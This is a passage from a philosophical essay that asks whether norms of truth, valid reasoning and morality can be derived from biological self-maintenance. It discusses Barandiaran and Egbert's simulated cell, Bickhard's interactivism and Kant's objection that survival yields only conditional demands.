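Canguilhem draws a similar contrast between organisms and societies. The way a lizard lives in its natural habitat shows what it needs, and no question arises about whether those needs are the right ones for it. But a single member of a society can challenge the society's norms, which shows that those norms are not built into the society as a lizard's are built into the lizard. Someone who asks whether a norm deserves obedience is asking for a reason. Kantian autonomy, in which the will is governed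 by its own rational law, requires a being that can ask this question, but Canguilhem's norm-setting does not.

It also does not restrict the content of the norms very much. During a famine, a man who learns to rob children can live in conditions that would have killed him before, so by this measure he may be healthier than his honest neighbor. Canguilhem does rank norms by how far they leave the organism able to establish others, which counts against habits that trap a person, such as an addiction. But this criterion gives no basis for choosing between two ways of life that leave someone equally flexible, and theft may leave a man more flexible than honesty does.

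A more immediate difficulty is telling when something has established a norm and when it has merely changed. A feverish body and an overheated engine both settle at a higher temperature. We lack a way to work out, from the processes inside a system, which changes are good for it.

### A simulated cell

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, used a computer model to try to supply this. They adopted Canguilhem's distinction between establishing a norm (setting the standard for an activity) and following one (acting in line with a standard already set). They also wanted to correct two faults in earlier models. Those models usually defined a safe range for variables such as food and water, and counted the organism as dead once a level left that range, so they could not represent a failure that the organism survives. And because the modelers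 often chose the range themselves, it was only a derived norm.

Barandiaran and Egbert's cell contains one kind of molecule, A, which stands for its entire metabolism. Two molecules of A combine with one of food, F, to make three of A. The reaction can also run backward, and A decays into waste. If [A] and [F] are the concentrations, then [A] changes over time as follows:

d[A]/dt = −kb[A]³/6 + kf[F][A]²/2 − kd[A]

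The constants are kb = 0.45, kf = 1 and kd = 1. The first term is the backward reaction, the second is production from food, and the third is decay. Production needs two molecules of A to meet, so it grows with the square of [A], while decay grows only in proportion to [A]. A cell with very little A therefore loses it faster than it can replace it. With more A, production exceeds decay. At high concentrations, the backward reaction, which grows with the cube of [A], stops [A] from rising further.

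When food is at 1.4, [A] can stay constant at 0, 1.76 or 7.57. The values 0 and 7.57 are stable, meaning that [A] returns to them after a small disturbance. The value 1.76 is a tipping point. If [A] starts above it, [A] moves toward 7.57. If [A] starts below it, [A] falls to 0 and the cell dies.

We can find the tipping point for other food levels by setting the rate of change to zero and dividing by [A]. A cell holds steady when [F] = 0.15[A] + 2/[A]. The lowest food level that allows this is just over 1.09, when [A] is about 3.65. If food stays below that level, the cell dies however much A it starts with.

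Suppose a cell has [A] = 2 in a place where the food level is 1.2. The figures for this case are calculated from the published equation. Production adds 2.4 per unit of time, but the backward reaction removes 0.6 and decay removes 2, so the cell loses A at a rate of 0.2. A food level of 1.3 would hold [A] steady, and an immediate rise above that would reverse the decline. At 1.4, the cell starts to gain A at a rate of 0.2 and eventually reaches 7.57. But if [A] has already fallen to 1 by the time more food arrives, only a level above 2.15 will save the cell.

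### The normative field

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the states of a living cell into three regions:

- In the **viable** region, the cell will stay alive if the food level stays as it is.
- In the **precarious** region, it is alive but will die unless the food level changes.
- In the **terminal** region, it is still alive but will die however the food level changes.

The boundary between viable and precarious follows from the equation, but the terminal region needs a further assumption. Under the equation alone, a fast enough rise in food could rescue a cell with any A left. Barandiaran and Egbert add that the food level cannot rise arbitrarily fast, for example because the membrane limits how quickly food enters. When [A] is low, each halving of it roughly doubles the food the cell needs, so food that rises too slowly never reaches the level needed.

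For each point in the precarious region, the normative field gives the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell into the viable region in time. A cell with little food needs only a gentle increase if it has plenty of A, because it has time, but a steep one if it is also short of A. For the cell with [A] = 2 and food at 1.2, the minimum is between 0.07 and 0.08 per unit of time. At 0.08, the cell stops shrinking only when food reaches nearly 1.5, because it keeps losing A in the meantime. At 0.07, the cell dies even if food keeps rising forever. If the membrane could not let food in any faster than that, this cell would already be in the terminal region, although it is only 0.1 short of the food it needs to hold steady.

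The field makes the norm a matter of degree, covering both whether the cell needs more food and how urgently.

### Three foragers

Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell move, basing its movement on the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles into a new, random direction. The simulated cell measures whether food is increasing with some random error, so it sometimes swims the wrong way. Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following as behavior whose effects correlate positively with the normative field. Here that means moving in a way that raises the food level when the cell needs more food.

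They started three cells at different distances from the richest food. One ended up safely in the viable region. Another started in the precarious region and headed toward the food, but then turned away from it for a while before becoming viable. It later left the viable region, came back, and survived. The third first drifted slightly away from the food, and [A] fell to about 2. It then moved in line with its norm, but too slowly, and died.

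This improves on models in which an organism is fine until it crosses a threshold, because it allows that a cell can make a mistake and survive, or do what its norm requires and die.

To study this more systematically, Barandiaran and Egbert replaced the erratic swimmer with one that always heads straight for the richest food. The adaptive region is the part of the precarious region where this behavior saves the cell, and the futile region is the part where it does not. By their equations, a cell with [A] = 2 and food at 1.2 would at first gain food at a rate of about 0.12, which is enough to save it. If the same cell started where food was 0.5, it would head for the richest food in the same way but die. Faster swimming or a richer environment might have saved it, but no such change would save a cell in the terminal region.

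### Whose norm is it?

The cell's own reactions determine the line between the viable and precarious regions, so to that extent the norm belongs to the cell. But the equation has two stable states, 0 and 7.57, and nothing in it makes one better than the other. We could define an opposite field that gives, for each point in the viable region, the smallest steady *reduction* in food that would kill the cell, and someone developing an antibiotic might find that field more useful. To call only the first field normative, we must already assume that the cell ought to live, the premise Corti found missing from the argument about hearts. The ice sheet from that discussion also has a tipping point, and a climate scientist could draw arrows showing how much cooling would save it.

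Barandiaran and Egbert draw on Kant to answer Hume. They suggest that norms follow from what makes a thing's existence possible, not from what the thing is, much as a norm against lying follows from what makes communication possible. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, develops this by arguing that an organism can exist for us to observe only if its parts have already met its norms. This is true, but Corti's rain, likewise, can exist only if the sun has already warmed the sea.

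Barandiaran and Egbert call the norms in their model "virtual" because the field consists of facts about what would happen under various conditions, and they say it makes no sense to credit the norms themselves with any causal effect. The norms can still be real, just as it can be a fact that a bridge would collapse under forty tons even if no truck that heavy ever crosses it. But the cell can't act on a norm that has no effect on it, and the derivation will need agents that act on their norms.

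Barandiaran and Egbert also say that a system like this may follow its norm blindly. The simulated cell responds to food but not to its own level of A, so it swims the same way whether it is starving or well fed. This works only because more food is always better in the model. They propose making movement depend on the level of A as well, so that the metabolism that establishes the norm would also influence the behavior that follows it. Many species of bacteria do adjust their movement to their metabolism.

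Requiring an organism to detect its whole normative field would be too demanding. A lethal dose of radiation is as bad for a person as a lethal lack of water, but people feel thirst and do not feel radiation. Organisms have to rely on proxies, quantities they can detect that usually rise and fall with their chances of survival. Sweetness is a fairly good proxy for nourishment, but dogs drink antifreeze because it is sweet.

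Following a helpful proxy isn't enough to make a norm the system's own, however. Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues have studied metal beads in a shallow dish of oil under a high voltage. Within a minute the beads gather into a branching tree, which moves toward sources of charge, changes shape to get past obstacles and repairs itself after damage. Although this looks very much like an animal foraging, the tree may simply be tending toward states that dissipate the electrical energy faster, and this tendency preserves the tree only because the experimenters chose a suitable voltage, dish and oil.

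The biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a system that controls more of its own conditions. In his "autogen", a group of molecules speed up one another's production and also produce a molecule that assembles into a shell. The shell stops the others from drifting apart, and if it breaks they can form a new one. The autogen makes the constraints that hold it together, but it does little except rebuild itself, and it doesn't search for better conditions as the beads appear to. A cell that fully followed its own norm would have to both maintain itself and search for better conditions. It would respond to small differences in some proxy for its welfare, and its own metabolism would determine which proxy it responded to. The cell's behavior would then depend on how the cell was doing, though this would still not explain why its survival should count as success.

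The last limitation, that the simulated cell's organization is fixed, matters most for Canguilhem's idea. The cell can run short of food and recover, but it cannot change how it uses food or switch to another kind, so it cannot establish a new norm. By Canguilhem's definition it isn't healthy even when [A] is safely at 7.57. Real organisms can change in these ways. Some bacteria switch to lactose when glucose runs out, and animals exposed to a poison gradually can come to tolerate doses that would otherwise have killed them. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest extending the model to include such changes, which would alter the regions themselves. As it stands, their cell "establishes" a norm only in the sense that the norm arises from its metabolism, whereas Canguilhem meant that a living thing can replace one norm with another.

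### Malfunction by degrees

Barandiaran has since applied the normative field to the parts of organisms. He criticizes an account by Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, on which a part malfunctions when the body's regulatory system signals for a change that the part cannot make. Their example is a coronary artery that fails to widen when danger makes the heart pump faster. Barandiaran objects that this account does not cover an artery that is too narrow even when the body is at rest, or a nervous system that never sends the signal.

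In his own account, a part functions properly when its effects correlate positively with the normative field and are strong enough. It can fall short in any of these ways:

- **Subfunction:** it works in the right direction but too slowly, as when a cold body warms itself less than it needs to.
- **Malfunction:** it works in the wrong direction or at random, as when a cold body cools itself further.
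- **Nonfunction:** it does nothing when it needs to act.

This makes some progress with the malformed heart. Mossio and colleagues had to compare such a heart with the hearts of other human beings, but Barandiaran can take the standard from what the rest of this particular body needs. Cases in which something else does the organ's work are harder. If one kidney fails, the other filters more blood, and the patient may be no worse off for a while. Barandiaran argues that the failed kidney is still dysfunctional because the extra work gradually scars the healthy one. But this argument depends on the compensation causing harm. Suppose that, in the earlier case of the baby whose heart has never pumped, the machine does the heart's work without causing any harm. The baby's body then gets all the blood it needs, and the field shows nothing wrong. Barandiaran could point out, as he does with the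 kidney, that the rest of the anatomy is arranged for a working organ. That shows where a heart would fit, but it is less clear that it shows what this heart ought to be doing.

Barandiaran also suggests that some illnesses are better described as a shrinking of the region in which an organism can live than as a failure to follow the field. This is close to Canguilhem's view of disease, and in principle it makes the "shrunken" environment measurable. One could record how long someone can go without food, or how much exertion they can stand, and compare this with what they could manage before falling ill. A complete map is probably not feasible, and Barandiaran concedes that modeling the whole field of any real organism may not be either.

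Some organisms may have no viable region at all. If the simulated cell could burst from too much A as well as starve from too little, it might have to keep alternating between eating more and eating less. It would then be precarious for as long as it lived, and would survive only by constantly regulating itself. Barandiaran thinks real organisms are generally like this, since all known forms of life regulate themselves continuously.

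### Can a living cell be wrong?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of norms here at all. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo criticize Barandiaran and Egbert's model in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*. They accept that a cell has goals and can succeed or fail, but they deny that its behavior can be incorrect.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues begin by distinguishing a norm from a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and Manolo, a heavy smoker, is disposed to light any cigarette he sees. When a doctor warns him about his lungs, he still feels the pull but holds back, and they say a norm stops him. They see nothing in a bacterium that could hold back its dispositions in this way.

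The rest of their case comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil who has learned to add 2 does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004. When the teacher objects, he says he is doing the same as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", and so on. All his earlier answers fit both rules. If following a rule only meant acting on one's own interpretation of it, any answer could be correct, and the word would have no use. So a rule-follower has to be able to tell what is right from what merely seems right. Heras-Escribano and colleagues think nobody can do this without having been corrected by others. So they think norms require a community, with shared criteria of correctness and sanctions for getting things wrong. A cell has no community, so they conclude that "the only wrong cell is the dead one", meaning that no living cell can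 be wrong.

Graded failure resolves part of this objection, because the forager that turned away from its food and later recovered went wrong, by the standard of the normative field, without dying. Heras-Escribano and colleagues also say that we cannot distinguish a failure due to the cell's behavior from one due to a hostile environment, but in the model we can. A cell that swims away from food it could have reached fails through its own behavior, while a perfect climber in the futile region fails because of its environment.

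The normative field also avoids the pupil's problem in one respect. The pupil could make 1004 correct by reinterpreting the rule, but no interpretation will keep a cell alive at [A] = 2 if the food stays at 1.2. The amount of food needed for survival doesn't depend on what seems right to the cell, but nothing seems right to the cell at all. When the random error sends it in the wrong direction, no process inside it compares the faulty measurement with the true one, and it would behave the same way if the measurement had been correct. So the cell is at most subject to a standard. It doesn't follow that standard the way a pupil follows a rule, even if its movements correlate with the normative field.

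Still, the demand for a community looks too strong. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food, even if it has never met another rat that could correct it. Its own experience has changed what it does, which doesn't happen to the simulated cell. Whether the rat was *mistaken* about the food, or only made ill by it, depends on whether an animal can take something to be safe.

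## Step three: from biological success to truth and valid reasoning

A rat can be mistaken about a food only if it takes the food to be something it is not. Mark Bickhard's theory, interactivism, tries to explain how a living thing could come to do this. As *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates the theory, a representation is a system's anticipation of how its further interactions with its surroundings could go, and such anticipations arise from the activity by which the system maintains itself. These anticipations need not be conscious. Someone who climbs a dark staircase and lifts her foot for a step that isn't there has anticipated the step, even if she was thinking about something else.

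Many other theories of representation start from a match between an inner state and an outer thing. Suppose a bacterium's sugar receptor also responds to saccharin, a sweetener the bacterium cannot digest. If the receptor's state represents whatever reliably causes it, it represents "sugar or saccharin" and is correct in both cases. Bickhard argues in *Interactive Knowing* that the match either exists or doesn't, so a representation cannot exist and be wrong on these theories. He adds that codes cannot be the basic kind of representation. Three dots stand for "S" in Morse code only because people already know the dots, the letter and the connection between them.

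### How far the bacterium gets

Bickhard builds up to anticipation in stages. A candle flame has only simple self-maintenance, because it helps keep itself burning but cannot switch to another activity when the wax runs out. Recursive self-maintenance is the ability to switch activities as conditions change, in order to keep maintaining oneself. The bacterium has this ability because, like the simulated cell, it keeps swimming while sugar is increasing and otherwise tumbles. To do this, it needs a way to tell the two conditions apart and a mechanism that connects each one with the right activity. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of switching as the threshold at which a system's environment becomes meaningful to it.

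Suppose the bacterium is in water that contains no sugar, but in which saccharin gets steadily more concentrated in one direction. Its receptor responds as it would to sugar, so it swims toward the saccharin. This would help it only if there were food ahead. Bickhard, in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, says that an activity presupposes the conditions under which it would succeed, and he treats those conditions as its implicit content. The bacterium's swimming therefore presupposes food, even though nothing inside the bacterium has to stand for food, and in this case the presupposition is false.

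The standard for success at this stage is survival. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard says that the appropriateness of an action derives from the norm of contributing to the system's continued existence. That seems to bring back Corti's problem about where the norm comes from. Bickhard responds by challenging Hume's argument against deriving "ought" from "is". He thinks it assumes that any new term in a conclusion must abbreviate terms in the premises, and so can always be translated back into factual language. But the mathematician David Hilbert's axioms for geometry define "point" and "line" only by how the two relate, and nobody can replace those words with earlier ones. Bickhard admits that this doesn't show how to derive a norm. It removes one reason for thinking such a derivation impossible, but leaves Corti's question unanswered because Corti objected to the inference,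 not the vocabulary.

It is less clear whether the bacterium anticipates anything, and Bickhard has given different answers. In *Interactive Knowing* he finds truth and falsity already in the triggering of its swimming. In *Normativity*, Allen and Bickhard (2011) describe its activity only as appropriate or inappropriate, and introduce success, failure and truth when they discuss the frog. A frog may have a fly in one place, a worm in another and a predator overhead. A single trigger for a single response isn't enough, so the frog needs some indication of each thing it could do. Each indication can be wrong even if the frog never acts on it.

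The stricter answer seems better. Calling the bacterium's presupposition false adds nothing to saying that the swimming won't feed it, whereas the frog can have a false indication that never harms it. Even the frog's content is modest, though. Bickhard says the frog need not represent the fly or its location, only that the frog is in a situation for a certain kind of tongue-flicking and eating.

### Finding out that one was wrong

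Bickhard also requires system-detectable error, meaning error that the system itself can detect, not just an outside observer. Without it, he argues, no creature could learn from its mistakes. An old skeptical argument concludes that such detection is impossible, because we would have to step outside ourselves to compare our representations with the world. Bickhard replies that a creature can check the consequences instead. A frog that snaps up a pebble is prepared for what usually happens inside it when it catches a fly. When something else happens, the mismatch can affect what the frog does next, even if the frog has no second representation of the pebble.

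Bickhard cites the bacterium as a very simple example of error detection, since it detects that it is heading down a gradient and corrects its course. He grants that this guides its behavior but is not learning. If the bacterium drifts away from saccharin, however, it tumbles until it is heading back, and it detects no error as long as the concentration is rising. It can detect that it is going the wrong way along the gradient, but not that saccharin is not food.

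Real bacteria differ in how easily they can be misled. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes experiments, published by Julius Adler in 1969, which showed that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals it cannot metabolize. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't metabolize, and if researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops responding to that attractant only. So it presumably wouldn't swim toward saccharin. This protects it from making the mistake but doesn't enable it to discover one. To do that, a creature would have to anticipate being fed, register that it hasn't been, and respond differently to the same stimulus next time. Allen and Bickhard describe this kind of learning as variation and selection, in which a creature constructs new ways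 of interacting and retains those that work.

The saccharin case also shows that Bickhard has two standards of error, which can conflict. By the standard of survival, the bacterium is in error because swimming toward saccharin does nothing to keep it alive. By the standard of anticipation, an error occurs when an interaction doesn't go as the creature is prepared for it to go. If the bacterium is prepared for anything, it is prepared for the concentration to keep rising. The concentration does keep rising, so by this standard the bacterium is not in error.

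### Reflection, reasoning and values

The last stage is reflection, which Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, explains as higher-level processes interacting with lower-level ones, much as the body interacts with the world. Suppose a hungry woman drinks several cups of tea sweetened with saccharin and feels no stronger. She can conclude that the tea had no sugar, as an animal that can learn might in its own way. But she can also examine her habit of judging food by its sweetness and decide not to rely on it.

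In *Notes on the Negative Side of Rationality*, Bickhard (2004) builds his theory of reason on discoveries like hers. He calls knowledge of what can go wrong "critical principles" and considers it a central and neglected part of rationality. On his view, values have a similar origin, as goals about one's other goals. The woman may want sweet things and also want to care less about them. Logic comes later, once people have language and can consciously reflect. Bickhard thinks rational creatures constructed it to avoid a very wide range of errors. The bacterium cannot reflect in this way, because it has no process that examines its own switching between swimming and tumbling.

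### A rabbit that is usually wrong

If survival is to make truth the standard for belief, true beliefs must be the ones that keep a creature alive. An invented example shows how this can fail. A rabbit hears fifty faint rustles in a season, and on average a fox causes one of them. If the rabbit stays put when the fox is there, the fox catches it half the time, so each decision to stay carries a 1 percent risk of death. If the rabbit runs, it always escapes the fox, but running uses energy and interrupts feeding, which adds a 0.1 percent risk of death each time.

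A rabbit that always believes there is no fox, and goes on eating, is right roughly 49 times in 50. Its chance of surviving the season is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. A rabbit that always believes there is a fox, and runs, is wrong roughly 49 times in 50, but its chance of surviving is 0.999^50, or about 95 percent.

This comparison slightly understates the value of accuracy, because the first rabbit treats a small chance of a fox as no chance. A third rabbit might correctly estimate the chance at 2 percent and weigh the risk of staying against the risk of running. The table shows how many of a thousand rabbits of each type would survive, first when running carries little risk and then in a hard winter, when it carries a 2 percent risk.

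| Rabbit | Running costs little | Hard winter |
|---|---|---|
| Believes there is no fox, and stays | 605 | 605 |
| Believes there is a fox, and runs | 951 | 364 |
| Estimates the chance, and weighs the risks | 951 | 605 |

Leaving aside the extra brain tissue it needs, the third rabbit never does worse than the others, so accuracy and survival are connected, especially where conditions vary. But it needs that tissue to keep its estimate of the danger separate from its decision to run. If a rabbit always loses little by running, and the extra tissue adds even a slight risk of starvation, the alarmist will survive more often than either accurate rabbit. The climate therefore determines whether accuracy helps a rabbit survive, but it doesn't affect whether the alarmist's belief was true or whether the evidence supported it.

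Bickhard could deny that the alarmist believes anything false. If the frog's state means only that it can eat here, perhaps the rabbit's alarm means only that running is worthwhile here, which is true when running takes little effort. This removes the conflict between truth and survival, but the alarm is then no longer about foxes, and "true" means roughly "useful". We could not use that notion of truth to explain what is wrong with a comforting belief that mouldy bread is fresh.

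He does better to rely on the standard of anticipation. If the rabbit's alarm includes readiness for a chase and no chase comes, the anticipation was false, even if the rabbit is doing well. And a rabbit that correctly anticipates where the fox will spring from may die anyway. I think this is the right way to separate truth from survival, but it changes the role of self-maintenance in the theory.

 

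Survival may explain why there are creatures that anticipate anything, but it no longer determines which of their anticipations are true.

The standard of anticipation also has gaps. The alarmist runs before it can see whether a fox is there, so it doesn't find out when it is wrong. A creature can also avoid being wrong by anticipating very little, as the bacterium does. William James pointed out in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that seeking truth and avoiding error are different aims, and that someone who cares only about avoiding error may do best to believe nothing. A creature's anticipations can therefore rarely be disappointed while it still violates the norm of believing what the evidence shows.

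### Logic and the laws of thought

The alarmist's response has the form of an argument: if there is a fox, the grass rustles; the grass is rustling; so there is a fox. The argument is invalid because wind rustles grass too, and it remains invalid even when using it saves a rabbit's life.

Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, pressed this point against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people think. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he wrote that if we confuse a proposition's being true with someone's thinking it, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem will have to allow for the phosphorus in the human brain. In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. A believer in psychologism can only report that they think differently from us. Frege wanted to ask which of us is right, and held that the laws of logic are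 laws of truth, which apply to both.

Edmund Husserl also argued in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901) that psychological laws rest on observation, so they are approximate and new observations could overturn them. The law that a statement and its denial cannot both be true is neither approximate nor a generalization about minds. He also compared the mind to a calculating machine. The laws of mechanics explain why the machine displays a certain number, but we need arithmetic to find out whether that number is the correct sum.

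These arguments still apply if biology replaces psychology. Even a complete account of how self-maintaining creatures came to reason would be an account of the machine. And if a species flourished by always reasoning like the alarmist, its reasoning would be valid under a theory that based validity on flourishing.

### Reasons and causes

Wilfrid Sellars made a related objection about knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that when we say someone knows something, we place her state in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than just describing it. John McDowell developed this in *Mind and World* (1994). If a blow to the head makes a man believe the bread is fresh, the blow may excuse his belief, but it doesn't justify it. McDowell thinks the same is true of any merely causal impact of the world on the senses. Following Sellars,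 he calls the view that such impacts can justify beliefs the "Myth of the Given".

The woman with the tea shows the difference between a reason and a cause. The tea's sweetness gives her a reason to believe that it contains sugar. When she reads "saccharin" on the packet, she loses that reason, although the tea tastes as sweet as before. The bacterium's receptor causes a response but gives the bacterium no reason to believe anything.

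*NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* discusses McDowell's charge that the philosopher Gareth Evans fell for the Myth of the Given. Evans held that experience has content before any concepts are involved, and McDowell replied that Evans was not entitled to the word "content". The paper accepts the objection and concludes that if such content is to explain how concepts develop, we must describe it without presupposing truth conditions. This is a problem for Bickhard, who wants to explain concepts through anticipations that are already true or false.

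Reflection does not seem to solve the problem, even though it lets the woman revise what she infers from sweetness. Bickhard describes reflection as one process interacting with another, which is again a causal relation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper about language models, argues that a system could model its own operation and report on it reliably without taking part in giving and asking for reasons. In that practice, a report is a commitment that others can challenge. The paper also claims that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. This claim seems too strong when applied to error, as does the demand for a community made by Heras-Escribano and colleagues. It is more plausible for reasons, which are things a person could offer to somebody else.

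### Standards that outgrow their first use

Bickhard replies that reasoning begins with avoiding particular errors but creates standards that apply far more widely. A herder who matches pebbles to sheep will make fewer mistakes about whether any have strayed. He can also ask which piles of pebbles he could arrange in equal rows, and that question eventually leads people to the proof that there is no largest prime number. The proof is of no use to the herder, and its correctness doesn't depend on any facts about sheep.

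He also argues that rationality cannot consist in following logic. People have developed increasingly powerful logics over the centuries, and no logic can construct one more powerful than itself. If rationality consisted in following logic, developing these logics would not have been rational. For example, traditional logic had no good way to show that if every horse is an animal, every horse's head is an animal's head, an inference that the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan discussed. People could see that something was missing, and Frege's logic later supplied it.

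This is a good argument against identifying reason with any one logical system, but it also supports Frege. People could recognize a gap in the old logic only because the inference about horses was already valid. They then constructed a system for proving it. Bickhard himself calls logic a domain of *possible* error, and an error that is possible before anyone has made or noticed it depends on a standard that already exists.

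The two views may be compatible. An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. So once a creature has beliefs that can be true or false, the inferences that could lead it from truth to falsehood are fixed, whether or not avoiding them would help it. Self-maintenance might then explain how creatures with such beliefs came to exist, without explaining why the laws of logic hold. Bickhard's account of minds needs only the first explanation, but deriving rational norms from life requires something closer to the second.

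*Why Bayesian Rationality Is Empty, Perfect Rationality Doesn't Exist* presents a dilemma about why anyone should be rational. If we should be rational because it serves our interests, rationality is just a means to an end. If its principles have only their own appeal to support them, committing to them is irrational. The paper's answer is that a conception of rationality should recommend itself. Bickhard likewise says that on his model being rational is itself rational, and that he doesn't have to show that it leads closer to the truth. But this standard is easy to meet, since a horoscope could include advice to trust horoscopes. Bickhard can reply that critical principles, unlike horoscopes, can be corrected by the errors they help to reveal. This is a real advantage, but only to someone who already cares about avoiding error.

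### The five tests

This step passes the test of error, at least for creatures that anticipate, and does so more convincingly than the account of hearts did. When a creature registers a failed anticipation and corrects itself, the failure functions much as we expect an error to. This makes it harder to dismiss as a mere mismatch, whereas Corti could say that a stopped heart is only the end of a causal process. Such self-correction is the kind of evidence that was missing for the claim that norms are limits on survival.

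It also passes the test of ownership when the creature can register its own failures. The frog's preparation for a fly determines what would count as a failure, so no observer has to choose the standard. The saccharin bacterium passes less clearly, because only someone who knows what it can digest could say that it has gone wrong.

The bacterium cannot act on the norm, but a rat can change its behavior after a failure, and the woman can hold back from a conclusion because she sees that the evidence is poor. Human beings can therefore act on the norm, provided that reflection amounts to responding to reasons, which interactivism assumes more than it explains.

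Self-maintenance accounts for only part of the content of rational norms. The standard of anticipation gives something recognizable as truth, and validity along with it. But the norm of following the evidence requires the alarmist to give up its belief in the fox even when that belief is keeping it alive, and nothing in self-maintenance supports that requirement.

The test of authority likewise gives different results for the standard of truth and for a person's reason to meet it. If the starving man no longer cares whether he lives, his belief that the mouldy bread is fresh is still false, so the standard of truth doesn't depend on his wish to live. Interactivism explains why creatures that need to stay alive generally benefit from detecting their errors, but that explanation gives him no reason to meet the standard if he no longer cares about staying alive.

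## Kant's objection: survival yields only conditional demands

A man who no longer cares whether he lives also appears in Kant's *Groundwork*, though in his case grief has taken away the wish to live. Kant uses him to separate two demands that usually require the same thing: staying alive because one wants to, and staying alive because one ought to. If the separation holds, no norm that comes from survival could become a moral norm. Kant never set out his case for this as a single argument, and its parts lie scattered through the *Groundwork* and a later book. (Scholars cite both by volume and page of the German Academy edition, so 4:395 means page 395 of volume 4.)

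### What reason is for

Kant first argues that reason must have some purpose other than our preservation and welfare. He assumes that every instrument in an organism is the one best suited to its end. If nature's only end for a creature with reason and a will were its preservation and welfare, nature would have made a bad arrangement, because instinct would have prescribed the right actions more precisely and achieved that end more reliably (4:395). A newborn lamb, for example, finds the teat without thinking about it. Kant adds that people who devote their reason to enjoying life often end up less content and come to envy those who live closer to instinct (4:396). He concludes that the purpose of reason is to produce a good will.

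The weakest part of Kant's case is his argument that reason cannot be for survival because nature chooses the best instrument for each purpose and instinct would serve survival better. Evolution does not always produce the best possible instrument. People can choke, for example, because the human throat carries both food and air. Instinct is not always safer either. In the rabbit example, the rabbit that weighed its chances never did worse than those with a fixed response. Kant's evidence also concerns happiness more than survival, and a scholar can be discontented and still live a long life. So reason may well have evolved because it kept our ancestors alive.

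The argument is also odd for Kant to use, since it infers what reason is for from what nature intended. The rest of his case doesn't need it. Even if reason evolved to keep people alive, it would not follow that reason requires them to stay alive. Similarly, hands evolved for gripping, but nobody thinks that a pianist misuses them.

### Two reasons to stay alive

Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, including children, because a good reputation brings in business (4:397). His motive is easy to identify, since he has no particular fondness for his customers. The motive for staying alive is harder to identify. Kant thinks staying alive is a duty, but nearly everyone also wants to, and both motives lead to the same meals and visits to the doctor. Kant holds that the anxious care most people take of their lives conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because duty is not their motive.

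To separate duty from the wish to live, Kant imagines a grieving man who wants to die but keeps himself alive anyway, "not from inclination or fear, but from duty" (4:398). He wants to see whether any demand to stay alive remains once the wish to live is gone. He thinks one does, and that the man's conduct has moral content only then.

Someone who doubts that there is a duty to stay alive, perhaps because of patients in incurable pain, can still accept the distinction, since it applies equally well to honesty. It matters for deriving moral norms from biological ones because a biological norm can require exactly what a moral norm requires and still be a different norm. A theory of self-maintenance might therefore correctly identify what we must do to stay alive without explaining the unconditional demand Kant was looking for.

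### An end that everybody has

On Kant's view, a norm based on survival would be conditional even if nearly every living thing aims to survive and the grieving man is an exception. Happiness is an even stronger case, since he thought every human being seeks it by natural necessity (4:415). Yet the precept of prudence, which concerns the means to happiness, "is always hypothetical", because it commands an action only as a means to another aim (4:416).

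If everyone aboard a ship wants to reach port, good advice about the sails applies to all of them, but only because they want to get there. Similarly, if biologists showed that every organism has survival as an end, "eat" would apply to every organism only because of that end.

Survival differs from happiness in two ways that Kant does not discuss. First, its demands are clearer. Kant's complaint that nobody can say exactly what happiness consists in (4:418) hardly applies to survival. A doctor can tell whether a patient is alive, and "drink, or you will be dead within days" is almost as definite as Kant's example of a precise rule, bisecting a line by drawing two arcs (4:417). Second, its demands depend on a condition that is more likely to fail, because people sometimes give up the aim of surviving, whereas Kant thinks nobody gives up the aim of being happy.

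Kant also wants moral laws, such as "You ought not to lie," to hold for rational beings who are not human (4:389). No norm of survival would apply to a rational being that could not die and needed no food, but it could still lie to us, and most people would probably think it should not. Kant infers that a principle drawn from the special nature of human beings can be a maxim for them but never a law (4:425). Intuitions about immortal beings are not very strong evidence, though, and a naturalist could reasonably ask Kant for an argument about human beings.

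### The gallows

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:30), Kant imagines a man who says that he cannot resist his lust when the opportunity comes. Kant asks what the man would do if he were to be hanged outside the house as soon as he had satisfied it. Presumably, he would find that he could resist. Kant then supposes that the man's prince orders him to give false testimony against an honest man, and threatens him with the same gallows if he refuses. The man may not dare to say what he would do, but Kant thinks he must admit that he *could* refuse.

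In the first case, love of life defeats a powerful desire. In the second, something in the man opposes love of life itself, and it can hardly be a pleasure he looks forward to, since he will be dead. According to Kant, the man judges that he can refuse because he recognizes that he ought to. More generally, Kant holds that freedom makes the moral law possible, but that people learn they are free only through their awareness of that law.

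The example proves less than this. Natural selection can produce animals that give up their lives, such as honeybees, which usually die after stinging a mammal. The man's sense that he could refuse might come from an upbringing among people who despised false witnesses, and he might be wrong about what he is capable of. The example does show that people recognize a demand they take to apply even when obeying it would kill them. That demand cannot be a norm of self-maintenance, because self-maintenance favors giving the false testimony.

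### The argument in steps

Put together, Kant's case comes to this:

1. A moral demand binds every rational agent, whatever ends the agent has.
2. A norm of self-maintenance binds an agent because what it requires helps the agent continue to exist.
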